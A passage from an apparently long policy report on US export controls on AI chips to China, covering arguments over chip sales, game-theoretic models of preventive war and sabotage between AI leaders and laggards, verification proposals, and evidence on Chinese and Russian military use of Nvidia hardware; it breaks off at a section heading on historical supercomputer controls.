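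Supporters reply that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the controls. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made domestic chips a goal of its 2015 industrial plan. Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls. Bresnick argues that renewed sales would not change Beijing's plans, because it knows Washington could stop them again. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, told Congress that nobody in 1962 would have sold Moscow even America's second-best rocket technology to make it "addicted". He opposes licensing any advanced chip exports to China.

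These replies show that controls did not start China's chip programme, but controls may still have affected its speed. Cui Fan, a trade scholar who advises China's Commerce Ministry, describes such an effect in an essay translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. By his account, Beijing still hoped in mid-2025 that Washington would relax its controls, but between July and August it lost that hope and put more emphasis on protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition.

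China's behaviour since then complicates both sides' arguments. Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted purchases of some H200s that Washington had licensed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). This weakens the critics' case, because Beijing appears unwilling to let sales create dependence, but it also raises doubts about how badly China needs the chips. Feith suggests several other explanations for the restrictions, including that some officials were holding out for better chips or that Chinese companies were already getting them through smuggling and overseas data centres.

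Critics also warn of retaliation. China dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, and Triolo writes that every American missile guidance system contains such magnets. A policy meant to weaken the PLA could therefore slow American missile production. In December 2024, after a series of American controls, China banned exports of dual-use goods to American military users and said it would in principle refuse licences to send gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and that October it extended its controls to some goods made abroad with Chinese materials.

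It is harder to say how much of this was a response to chip controls. Triolo blames the controls for the licensing requirements China imposed in April 2025, but those came two days after President Trump announced new tariffs. The October measures are more closely connected to export controls. They came ten days after BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by organisations on the Entity List. Cui calls China's response reciprocal, but acknowledges that Beijing had been preparing the legal powers for years. Feith attributes Washington's later suspension of the ownership rule to Chinese threats of retaliation.

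Most critics would keep some controls. Huang accepts that national security requires limits on sales and says that Americans should always get the best chips first. Triolo wants to return to a sliding scale that restricts the newest generations of chips, with the threshold reviewed regularly.

### Who stands to gain

Huang has the clearest commercial interest. In 2025 he valued China's AI market at $50 billion and complained that it was effectively closed to American companies. At a hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of putting profit before security and of lying when he said that Americans need not worry about China's military getting Nvidia's chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's remarks are also hard to reconcile. In May he said that China had all the chips it needed, but he told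 the hearing that China, like every other global power, wants the most sophisticated ones (KIOS, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*).

Triolo also leads technology policy work as a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group. On the other side, Dario Amodei opposes chip sales because, he argues, they give China's own industry "a big boost" while it develops. He runs Anthropic, an AI company whose Chinese competitors would benefit from better chips. Cui is linked to the ministry that runs China's export controls.

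Some sceptics of export controls have no commercial interest in selling chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI or give the United States more time. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article about the political damage to Huang, still considers the protected market that controls create for Huawei the strongest argument against tighter rules.

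### What evidence could settle

Several of the disagreements are about facts:

- How many restricted chips do the important military tasks need, and do armed forces need them to train models or only to run them?
- How quickly can armed forces turn a better model into better weapons, intelligence or decisions? A two-year lead in models has little military value if adopting them takes five years.
- Is the delay growing or shrinking? The answer depends on China's output of chips, on smuggling and rentals, and on how fast developers reduce the computing power they need.
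- How much of China's progress in chipmaking would have happened without the controls? Growth since 2022 cannot answer this alone, because the subsidies began in 2014.
- Would Beijing let its companies depend on American chips if Washington sold them freely? If it would not, sales give China computing power without giving the United States much leverage.
- Could the United States replace Chinese rare earths before a cut-off reduced its production of weapons?

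## The argument that a wide AI gap between nuclear powers is dangerous

A third position on chip controls is that their success might be dangerous. A nuclear-armed state that expects to fall far behind may fear what the leader will later do with its advantage, and the leader has no easy way to credibly promise restraint. The state that is falling behind then has a reason to act while it still can.

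This argument is usually about AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) rather than chip sales. Export controls matter to it partly because they may widen the gap. They may also take away the trailing state's best peaceful option, which is to let the leader make the breakthroughs and then copy them. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggests in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that China might choose this option and would then have little reason to attack American laboratories. But chip controls are meant to leave China short of computing power, and *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that China might lack the computing power to compete even if it had the same models.

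### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

Wars are costly, so both sides could usually do better by agreeing beforehand to the outcome fighting would have produced. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon says the central puzzle about war is that wars recur despite their costs. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* considers two possible causes. One is private information, since a satellite can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides would accept a settlement but one of them will later be strong enough to break it.

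In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They see two main difficulties. Penalties that restrain Washington today, such as a damaged reputation or lost trade, might matter little if AI made the country far richer and stronger. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and existing ones may want more once they can get it.

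In one formal model, a public promise restrains an aggressive government only if it would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain from domination. Spending money in advance to show good faith does not help, because an aggressive government would spend it too, to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

### When a declining state fights

Patell and Guest credit the political scientist Robert Powell with the standard account of how a shift in power can cause war even when neither side is misinformed. In a simple version of the bargaining model he and Fearon developed, two states divide something worth 1 a year. Each state values next year's share at *d* times this year's, so owning the whole stake forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − *d*). If the laggard fights now, it wins the whole stake with probability *p* and suffers damage worth *c*. If it waits a year, its chance of winning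 falls to *q*.

- Fighting now is worth *p* ÷ (1 − *d*) − *c*.
- Waiting is worth at most 1 + *d* × (the larger of 0 and *q* ÷ (1 − *d*) − *c*).

The 1 is the whole of this year's stake, which is the most the leader can offer. From next year, the leader has to concede only what the weakened laggard could gain by fighting then, or nothing if it would gain nothing. The leader would promise more to avoid a war now, but would have no reason to keep the promise later. The laggard therefore fights now if fighting is worth more than waiting.

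With *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5, the results are:

| Cost of war to the laggard (*c*) | It fights now if its future chance of winning (*q*) is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.41 |
| 4 or more | It never fights |

If a war's cost equals the value of one year's possession of the disputed territory, an expected fall of about seven percentage points is enough to cause war. Tripling the cost hardly changes this threshold, because a higher cost also weakens the laggard's threats next year. But once the cost reaches four years' possession, fighting is worth no more to the laggard than what the leader can hand over immediately. Losing several cities would be worse than losing four years' possession of almost any disputed territory, which is why nuclear weapons suppress open war. The exception is a government that thinks its survival is at stake, because it would value survival so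 highly that even a terrible war might seem the smaller loss.

How fast the laggard declines matters more than the eventual size of the gap. If *c* is 1 and the laggard's chance of winning falls by five points a year, the leader can compensate the laggard each year, and the laggard never gains by going to war. Chip controls alone seem more likely to cause this kind of gradual decline. Something else would have to turn a few years' delay in AI into a sudden loss of power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one way this could happen, in which AI speeds up AI research and a small lead compounds until laggards cannot catch up.

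A laggard's existing weakness can also deter it from attacking. If *c* is 1 and its present chance of winning is 0.2 or less, it does not fight, however far that chance will fall. In the model, the greatest danger therefore comes from a state that is still strong but expects a steep decline. This partly supports the case for denial, since a gap that is already wide may be safer than one that is opening quickly. But a policy of widening the gap could be most dangerous in its early years.

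### Sabotage as a cheaper choice

Sabotage may be worthwhile for a state even when war would be too damaging. Suppose that war would inflict losses of 4 on the laggard and that its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.3. It will not fight. But if it could stop the decline, it could still threaten next year to fight a war with a net value of 1 to it, and the leader would have to concede at least that much. After the decline, the leader would have to concede nothing. Stopping the decline is therefore worth 0.9, discounted to today. Sabotage with a one-in-three chance of success would be worthwhile if the expected losses from it, including those from retaliation, were no more than 0.3, which is less than a tenth of the losses from war.

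In this model, if war cost 5 or more, the laggard's threat to fight would already not be credible, so the laggard would have no leverage for sabotage to protect. But real nuclear-armed states have other ways to bargain. James Fearon's chapter for Kreps and colleagues compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation. The weaker side can keep bidding even after losing on the battlefield, so it still has leverage that it may want to protect.

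Mueller lists many methods of attack, including hacking, physical sabotage, assassination and missile strikes. Defences may not deter the cheapest of them, because a small chance of success can justify an attack that costs almost nothing. Threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker that expects to remain anonymous. Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race either, since it might accept damage to its own AI industry in return for damage to a better one. But an attack small enough to deny may also be too small to delay the leader much.

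The state that leads in AI might also attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states to fight, both to secure its advantages for themselves and to deny them to rivals.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases a strategy on this threat. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the strategy mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, probably starting with cyberattacks and if necessary bombing data centres or power supplies. The prospect of sabotage should deter states from trying. Delaney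 explains that they present MAIM as a situation that already exists and that governments should make more stable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that their strategy also includes limits on the spread of advanced chips, so they do not treat sabotage as a replacement for export controls.

Delaney takes the United States as leader and China as saboteur, and breaks the prediction into three claims. Each probability assumes that the claims before it are true:

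- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these figures gives about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's judgements, and adding just ten percentage points to each raises the result to 39 per cent.

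The second claim is doubtful because China would fear escalation. Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead. There is also no obvious point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, so the United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time without giving China a clear occasion to act. Delaney counters that China could start with minor sabotage and escalate gradually, which would show Washington where the limit lay.

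Sabotage may also fail. The United States could move training underground or spread it across many sites, but this would take time and money, and computing power is currently concentrated in places that are fairly easy to damage. Delaney thinks Russia may have a stronger motive for sabotage than China, since it has little prospect of competing in AI otherwise.

The leading state would be reluctant to take the measures that would make MAIM more stable. Delaney's examples include building data centres far from towns and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what a project was doing and disrupt it without bombs. But security weak enough to let rivals disrupt a model would also let them steal it. A government that had spent years keeping chips from China would be unlikely to leave models trained on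 those chips exposed to theft.

### Insecure deterrents and automation

Even a government that does not attack or sabotage its rival may change how it controls its nuclear weapons. Political scientist Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that a state with an insecure deterrent will take the greatest risks with automation. Such a state may fear that an AI-assisted enemy will find its launchers, or win a conventional war before its leaders can decide what to do. It could then rely on software to interpret warning data, let local commanders fire, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that can stay at sea or in the air for months. These steps make a surprise attack less likely to succeed but an accident more likely.

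Horowitz expects the most danger early in a technology's life, when operators trust it too much, which he calls automation bias. Trust may fall too low after failures, before experience brings it closer to the system's real performance. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it. Denying a state the technology could therefore add to the danger by making the state feel less secure and by leaving its officers with less experience of advanced systems, though nobody has tested either effect.

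Autocratic leaders may want to automate their nuclear forces because they distrust their soldiers, even if they think their deterrent is secure. North Korea is autocratic and its deterrent is vulnerable, so evidence that it had automated its forces would not show whether it did so out of distrust or fear for its deterrent. Automation might also make some decisions safer if faster missile detection gave leaders more time to check a warning.

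Horowitz suggests that nuclear-armed states agree to keep people in control of launch decisions. If his argument is right, such an agreement is most needed for the least secure of these states, which may also be the most reluctant to sign it.

### Why a gap may cause less alarm

Fearon doubts that AGI would give its owner much power over a nuclear-armed state. The United States has a vastly larger economy and arsenal than North Korea but has been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons, and invading would be extremely dangerous. A lead in AI would add to American advantages that have so far done little to achieve this. In the bargaining model, the lagging state's position would barely decline unless AI could defeat its nuclear forces, which Fearon thinks unlikely.

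He accepts that attempts to restore a weakened deterrent could start a costly and dangerous arms race. He also thinks a deliberate first strike is less likely than one caused by mutual fear in a crisis. Better AI could therefore raise the risk of war without giving any country a usable advantage.

Leaders may also fail to notice the gap. Delaney writes that doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in the United States. If progress were very fast, Beijing might recognise the danger too late to act, and if it were slow, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. Preventive action is most plausible when a dangerous lead takes months or a few years to develop. A government that recognised the gap late, but still in time to act, would face the kind of sudden decline that makes fighting most attractive in the bargaining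 model.

Leaders can also see a threat where none exists. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He doubts that Washington could enforce this, because AI companies attract investment by promising dramatic results.

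### Reassurance, and why a leader may refuse it

The proposed remedies are meant to limit either the gap or what the leader can do with it. Aarne and Petrie would use AI chips for both. Each chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which could prove what the chip had been used for or block forbidden uses. They think such chips might support two kinds of promise.

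A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead. Governments could cap the computing power used for training, require leading models to be shared, or let each bloc shut down the others' chips by withholding their operating licences. The cap would be the easiest to check, but a country with better algorithms could still pull ahead.

A sovereignty guarantee would let the leading state keep its AI advantage if it did not develop technology that threatened other states' nuclear deterrents. Checking this could require monitoring the country's entire research system, because nobody can list in advance every discovery that might help find submarines or stop missiles.

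Rivals would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs each supply a guarantee processor and that the device shut down if the processors disagree. Inspectors would take apart a random sample, perhaps one chip in a thousand. This would detect large-scale cheating much more reliably than the theft of a secret model, which might take only one compromised chip. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. For a single chip, it would be 0.1 per cent. Patell and Guest report an estimate that the hardware could take several years to develop.

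Other proposals depend less on new hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting countries import advanced chips if an international agency certifies their regulation of frontier AI. Access to chips would then depend on inspection rather than on whether a country is a rival. But Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together and make agreements with adversaries only in the last phase. China could therefore gain chips and still fear the allied project.

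Patell and Guest suggest a form of escrow in which the United States would place many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its promise. Patell and Guest acknowledge that enough chips to restrain an aggressive government might be more than any American government would agree to place abroad. A country with a decisive military advantage might also take the chips back by force.

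The main objection to limiting the gap is that the leader would lose the advantage that export controls are supposed to preserve. Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer sovereignty guarantees and laggards to prefer a balance of power. Laggards have reason to insist on that balance early, while they still have the economic and military strength to bargain.

The history of nuclear agreements gives the objection some support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The same work argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other.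 If AI follows this pattern, the leader will accept limits only once the gap has narrowed, which is too late to prevent the danger of a wide gap.

Patell and Guest reply that restraint would benefit the leader by making an attack on it less likely. They point out that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability, even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war. Reassurance need not be perfect. A rival may already doubt that AI can deliver dominance, that the United States is close to it, or that Washington would use it to destroy another state. Modest steps such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike might then be enough, and they would need to work only until the rival caught up.

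A leading state that will not accept limits could still protect itself. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever the pace of progress. Spare capacity and better defences at data centres would make sabotage less rewarding without directly threatening anyone. But they would not reassure a rival about how the United States would use its lead.

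## How far military AI depends on restricted chips

Chip controls can weaken a rival's armed forces, or alarm its government, only if military AI depends on the restricted chips. This dependence varies greatly by use. A Russian drone can pick out its target with a module that costs a few hundred dollars, while training a leading language model takes thousands of the best chips. For the uses in between, most of the evidence comes from Chinese purchasing records, which show what the PLA wants more reliably than what it has.

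### The hardware for each use

| Military use | Example of hardware | Rough number of chips | Covered by the AI-chip controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets from a drone or missile | Nvidia Jetson Orin | 1 per weapon | No |
| Combining sensor data at a headquarters | Nvidia A100 or Huawei Ascend | A few to a few dozen | A100 only |
| Running or adapting a language model for planning or cyber work | Nvidia H100 or H200 | 2 to 16 | Yes |
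| Training a leading language model | Nvidia H100 or better | Thousands to 100,000 or more | Yes |
| Simulating parts of a weapon | Nvidia A100 | 8 to a few dozen | Yes |

Image recognition on a weapon needs the least computing power because the model is small and handles images from only one or two cameras. Combining satellite images, radar returns and other data at a headquarters takes more. The figure for that use is the least certain in the table because armed forces rarely disclose what hardware these systems use.

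Chinese developers have used both American and Chinese chips to find targets in satellite images. In an October 2025 review of patents, papers and tenders, Reuters found that the engineering university of the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, had trained a target-detection system on American A100 chips. Landship Information Technology, which supplies AI for Chinese military vehicles, claimed in a promotional paper that its system did similar work on Huawei chips and also coordinated radars and aircraft.

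Language models need much more memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, fills 140 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so running the model takes at least two.

Weapons simulation often means solving equations for airflow, stress or heat rather than using AI, but AI chips do that arithmetic quickly. In April 2026 an institute at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, paid for computing services using at least 24 A100s to run structural and fluid-dynamics simulations, according to Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*.

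### Cheap modules in Russian weapons

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed three civilians. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had concluded the drones were fully autonomous, partly because they carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. People had launched the drone towards the petrol station, but its onboard software chose the exact aim point. The software could recognise objects such as propane tanks, but the drone still hit an apartment building on the way.

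The drone's computer was a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia module for robots and cameras that costs as little as $249. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, Ukrainian investigators have linked the module to four families of Russian weapons, including an upgraded Shahed attack drone and the S-71M cruise missile.

The missile's module appears to be an Orin NX, which is advertised as performing up to 157 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers in its calculations. Without this shortcut, its TPP is about 78.5 × 8 = 628, or one twenty-fifth of an H100's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* reports that markings on the chip suggest it was packaged in March 2025, three years after Western governments greatly tightened their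 sanctions on Russia. Nvidia says it does not sell these modules in Russia but that second-hand ones are easy to find. Under any export rules, it would be very hard to keep such a common product from a determined buyer.

These modules could help attack nuclear forces, but mainly in the last few kilometres of a weapon's flight. A missile carrying one might recognise a mobile launcher at close range, but the attacker would first have to find roughly where the launcher was. That search depends on satellites, other sensors and the computers that combine their data.

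### The case against compute thresholds

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American policy has come to assume that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power its developers used, and therefore that restricting chips is enough to prevent misuse. They call this belief a mirage, and think it took hold because officials can count chips and inspect shipments but cannot easily measure what a model would do in a war.

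For some military AI, developers need the right images more than they need powerful chips. Ukraine's armed forces run image-recognition models on Jetson modules. These models have only millions of parameters, making them about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. A Chinese data set called Zhousidun is used to train models that find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

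Their other examples are Chinese language models such as DeepSeek's R1, whose developers used chips that complied with the export rules. These models are weaker evidence because R1's success may show only that the first limits, which BIS tightened in October 2023, were too loose.

Gupta and Reddie accept that computing power matters but think a fixed threshold is a poor substitute for testing what a system can do. They would define a weaponised system by its intended use or its demonstrated ability to cause harm. Independent testers would set specific tasks, such as recognising targets with a degraded sensor or writing a working exploit for a software flaw, and record which combinations of data, algorithms and hardware succeeded. Officials would then set chip thresholds based on the results.

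The proposal would clarify what the controls can achieve, but it might not give officials anything better to control. If a test showed that a $249 module was enough to guide a missile, BIS could hardly set the threshold low enough to cover it. Restricting the largest chips may still be worthwhile if it slows other military uses, even though it would not prevent missile guidance.

### What Chinese military buyers request

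The PLA publishes many of its smaller purchases as open tenders, partly to attract companies outside the traditional defence industry. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find and translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves.

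The tenders cover almost every use of AI in intelligence, command and targeting. Some buyers wanted to identify submarines from sonar recordings, model ocean noise and temperature, or fuse data from several sensors to track ships. One wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were three to six months away, which suggests that the buyers were seeking experiments more than finished systems. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. They had no access to classified tenders and could not tell whether the PLA had adopted any of the results.

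That study mostly left out tenders for chips. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026, examined them and found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, for research on how objects appear to radar-type sensors and infrared cameras. Another buyer wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide A100s or the older V100s. A core-hour is one processor core running for an hour, so the request equaled about 1,140 cores running for a year, which a few dozen ordinary server processors could supply.

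WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, looked at a longer period. Its analyst John Costello examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and identified 374 companies involved in the trade. More than 540 records named a chip model, as WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains:

| Nvidia chip | Records naming it | When the United States restricted its sale to China |
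|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | October 2023 |

These figures count records, not chips, and some of the records predate the restrictions. Costello told the Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The records are less conclusive. Some show that suppliers agreed to deliver the chips but do not document delivery, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

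The controls did cause trouble for buyers. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the PLA's Cyberspace Force, failed to complete some purchases after the 2022 and 2023 rules and had to advertise them again in another form. Costello thinks the PLA took about a year to adapt, by lowering some technical requirements, buying through shell companies and renting computing time. Some buyers asked for American chips inside Chinese-branded servers so that the order looked like a domestic purchase.

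Universities are another channel. C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, counted at least 56 restricted chips worth about $1.7 million in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. The buyers were universities and research institutes, not PLA units, and their stated purposes included medical AI and the remote control of a container terminal. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* nevertheless says several of the institutions have links with the defence industry. At least one of its examples was a tender the university had not yet awarded. A follow-up by C4ADS (2026) argues that the true number is almost certainly higher, because its count covers about six months and includes only chips named in the documents.

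Deals by Northwestern Polytechnical University show why renting appeals to such buyers. The United States put the university on the Entity List in 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000, officially for its management school. Earlier that year its cybersecurity school had rented a server with eight H200s for seven months to adapt AI models. The rental cost 441,700 yuan, about the price of a single chip. Baptista found little in the records about where the rented servers were or how the suppliers had obtained the chips.

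### Whether the chips serve nuclear weapons work

The Times reported that the buyers in WireScreen's records included units "that work on nuclear explosive simulations", but this does not establish that any tender requested chips for that purpose. The most specific military use the Times describes is in cyber operations. In January 2024, a PLA unit in Beijing asked for four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program.

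Stronger evidence comes from China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics. According to DatacenterDynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans*, the Wall Street Journal found that the academy had obtained American chips at least a dozen times since 2020, including some from Nvidia and Intel. The newspaper also found at least 34 research papers by the academy that mentioned American chips. Nuclear experts thought at least seven of these papers concerned maintaining nuclear weapons. So American chips have probably supported nuclear weapons work in China. But maintaining an existing stockpile is different from using AI to design a new weapon, and the academy could do much of this work on older or Chinese processors.

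### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia considers the quantities trivial. Its spokesman John Rizzo told the Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare". In a statement to The Wire China for its article *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, Nvidia also dismissed the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs".

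Rizzo is right about the scale of most purchases. Many of the university records concern a single server with eight chips, according to Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*. If each of WireScreen's 540 records concerned eight chips, the total would be 4,320, less than a twentieth of Rizzo's figure of 100,000. But in the largest contract that WireScreen documented, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology awarded about $55 million for a cluster of 474 servers. If each held eight AI chips, the cluster would have 3,792, which is enough to train a large language model but far short of Rizzo's figure.

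Instead of training its own model, however, an armed force can fine-tune an existing one, which means giving it some extra training on specialised data. A few dozen chips can be enough for this, though they are of little use for building a leading model. Suppose that the PLA laboratory used its sixteen H100s to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion word-fragments of military text. By the usual rule of thumb, this would take 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the laboratory would finish in about 18 hours. Training the same model from scratch on 10 trillion fragments would take it nearly 21 years.

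The comparison with 100,000 chips also leaves out models that the PLA adopts from civilian companies such as DeepSeek, which train them on American chips. Epoch AI research cited by The Wire China found that more than 90 per cent of 130 language models released in China from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

The PLA is clearly interested in these models. In late 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported that dozens of procurement documents in six months had called for tools based on DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick report that one unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Others wanted to use DeepSeek to command groups of uncrewed vehicles or to simulate attacks in a cyber training range. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's civilian laboratories would also slow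 the PLA. Many of the models were partly copied from American ones through distillation, so chips are not their only American input.

The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s, however, wanted models far smaller than the best available. If mid-sized models are good enough for much of the PLA's work, a delay at the frontier may not matter to it for years. Washington also cannot recall an open-weight model that the PLA has already downloaded.

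Rizzo's claim about domestic chips is harder to assess. Some military contractors advertise that they use only Huawei chips, and many PLA tenders require domestic technology. But Reuters found 35 recent patent applications from military-linked universities that mentioned A100s and only 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Researchers may have bought the A100s before the ban, or preferred familiar software. In either case, the patents would be weak evidence that the researchers could not have used Chinese chips.

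### A frontier model at war

The American armed forces can use the best chips and the best models, so their experience gives some idea of what a state without that access might lack. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, helps commanders combine intelligence and choose targets. It helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The Next Web reported in June that Maven was then running Claude, Anthropic's family of language models.

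This counts against Triolo's early-2026 view that there was no evidence of an armed force using an advanced generative model that would be decisive in a future war. It does not refute him, because Maven also relies on ordinary databases and image-recognition software. Nobody has published a breakdown of what Claude contributed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. If the intelligence was outdated, a better language model might have processed the wrong target faster without correcting the error.

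### Which military uses chip denial can slow

Denying advanced chips does almost nothing to stop image recognition on drones and missiles. It also does little to stop a headquarters from running an existing open-weight model, since smugglers, rental companies or Huawei can supply the few servers needed. It probably does little to stop most work on single sensors either.

Denying chips is more likely to slow the training of new general-purpose models, and so whatever the PLA later builds on them. It can also limit how widely the PLA uses a model. One server may be enough for a laboratory, but thousands of officers or uncrewed vehicles using large models at the same time would need far more. A lack of computing power might also constrain ocean surveillance. Probasco and colleagues found separate requests for computing power and data storage to support models of the undersea environment, which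 could help the PLA find submarines.

A gap in model quality may matter most in cyber operations because attackers compete directly with defenders. An attacker using a model to look for software flaws has to find one that the defender, perhaps with a better model, has not already repaired. A missile's image-recognition software only has to be good enough to recognise a destroyer. A delay of a few months could therefore matter in cyber operations even if it made no difference to missile guidance.

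Some direct evidence suggests that controls have slowed Chinese military research. Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that the American restrictions had affected its AI work "to some degree". He did not say which work was affected or by how much.

Tests like those Gupta and Reddie propose could reveal more about how far military AI depends on restricted chips than another count of tenders would. Researchers could give the same military task to a frontier model and a year-old open-weight one, and run each on Nvidia and Huawei chips. If the older model on Huawei chips did nearly as well at fusing sensor data, denying China Nvidia chips would have little effect on that use. Delivery records would show how many of the requested chips the PLA received. It would also help to know how often Chinese buyers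 abandoned projects for lack of chips, and how often they continued with Huawei's.

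## What happened when nuclear states were denied supercomputers

American governments have tried to keep powerful computers out of other countries' nuclear programmes since at least 1964. In most known cases the country found a substitute within about four years, by building its own machine, linking weaker ones together or buying a restricted model from a company that had not asked for a licence. The Soviet Union stayed behind for much longer even though it stole Western technology on a huge scale, because its industry made poor use of what it stole.

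### CoCom and the Soviet lag

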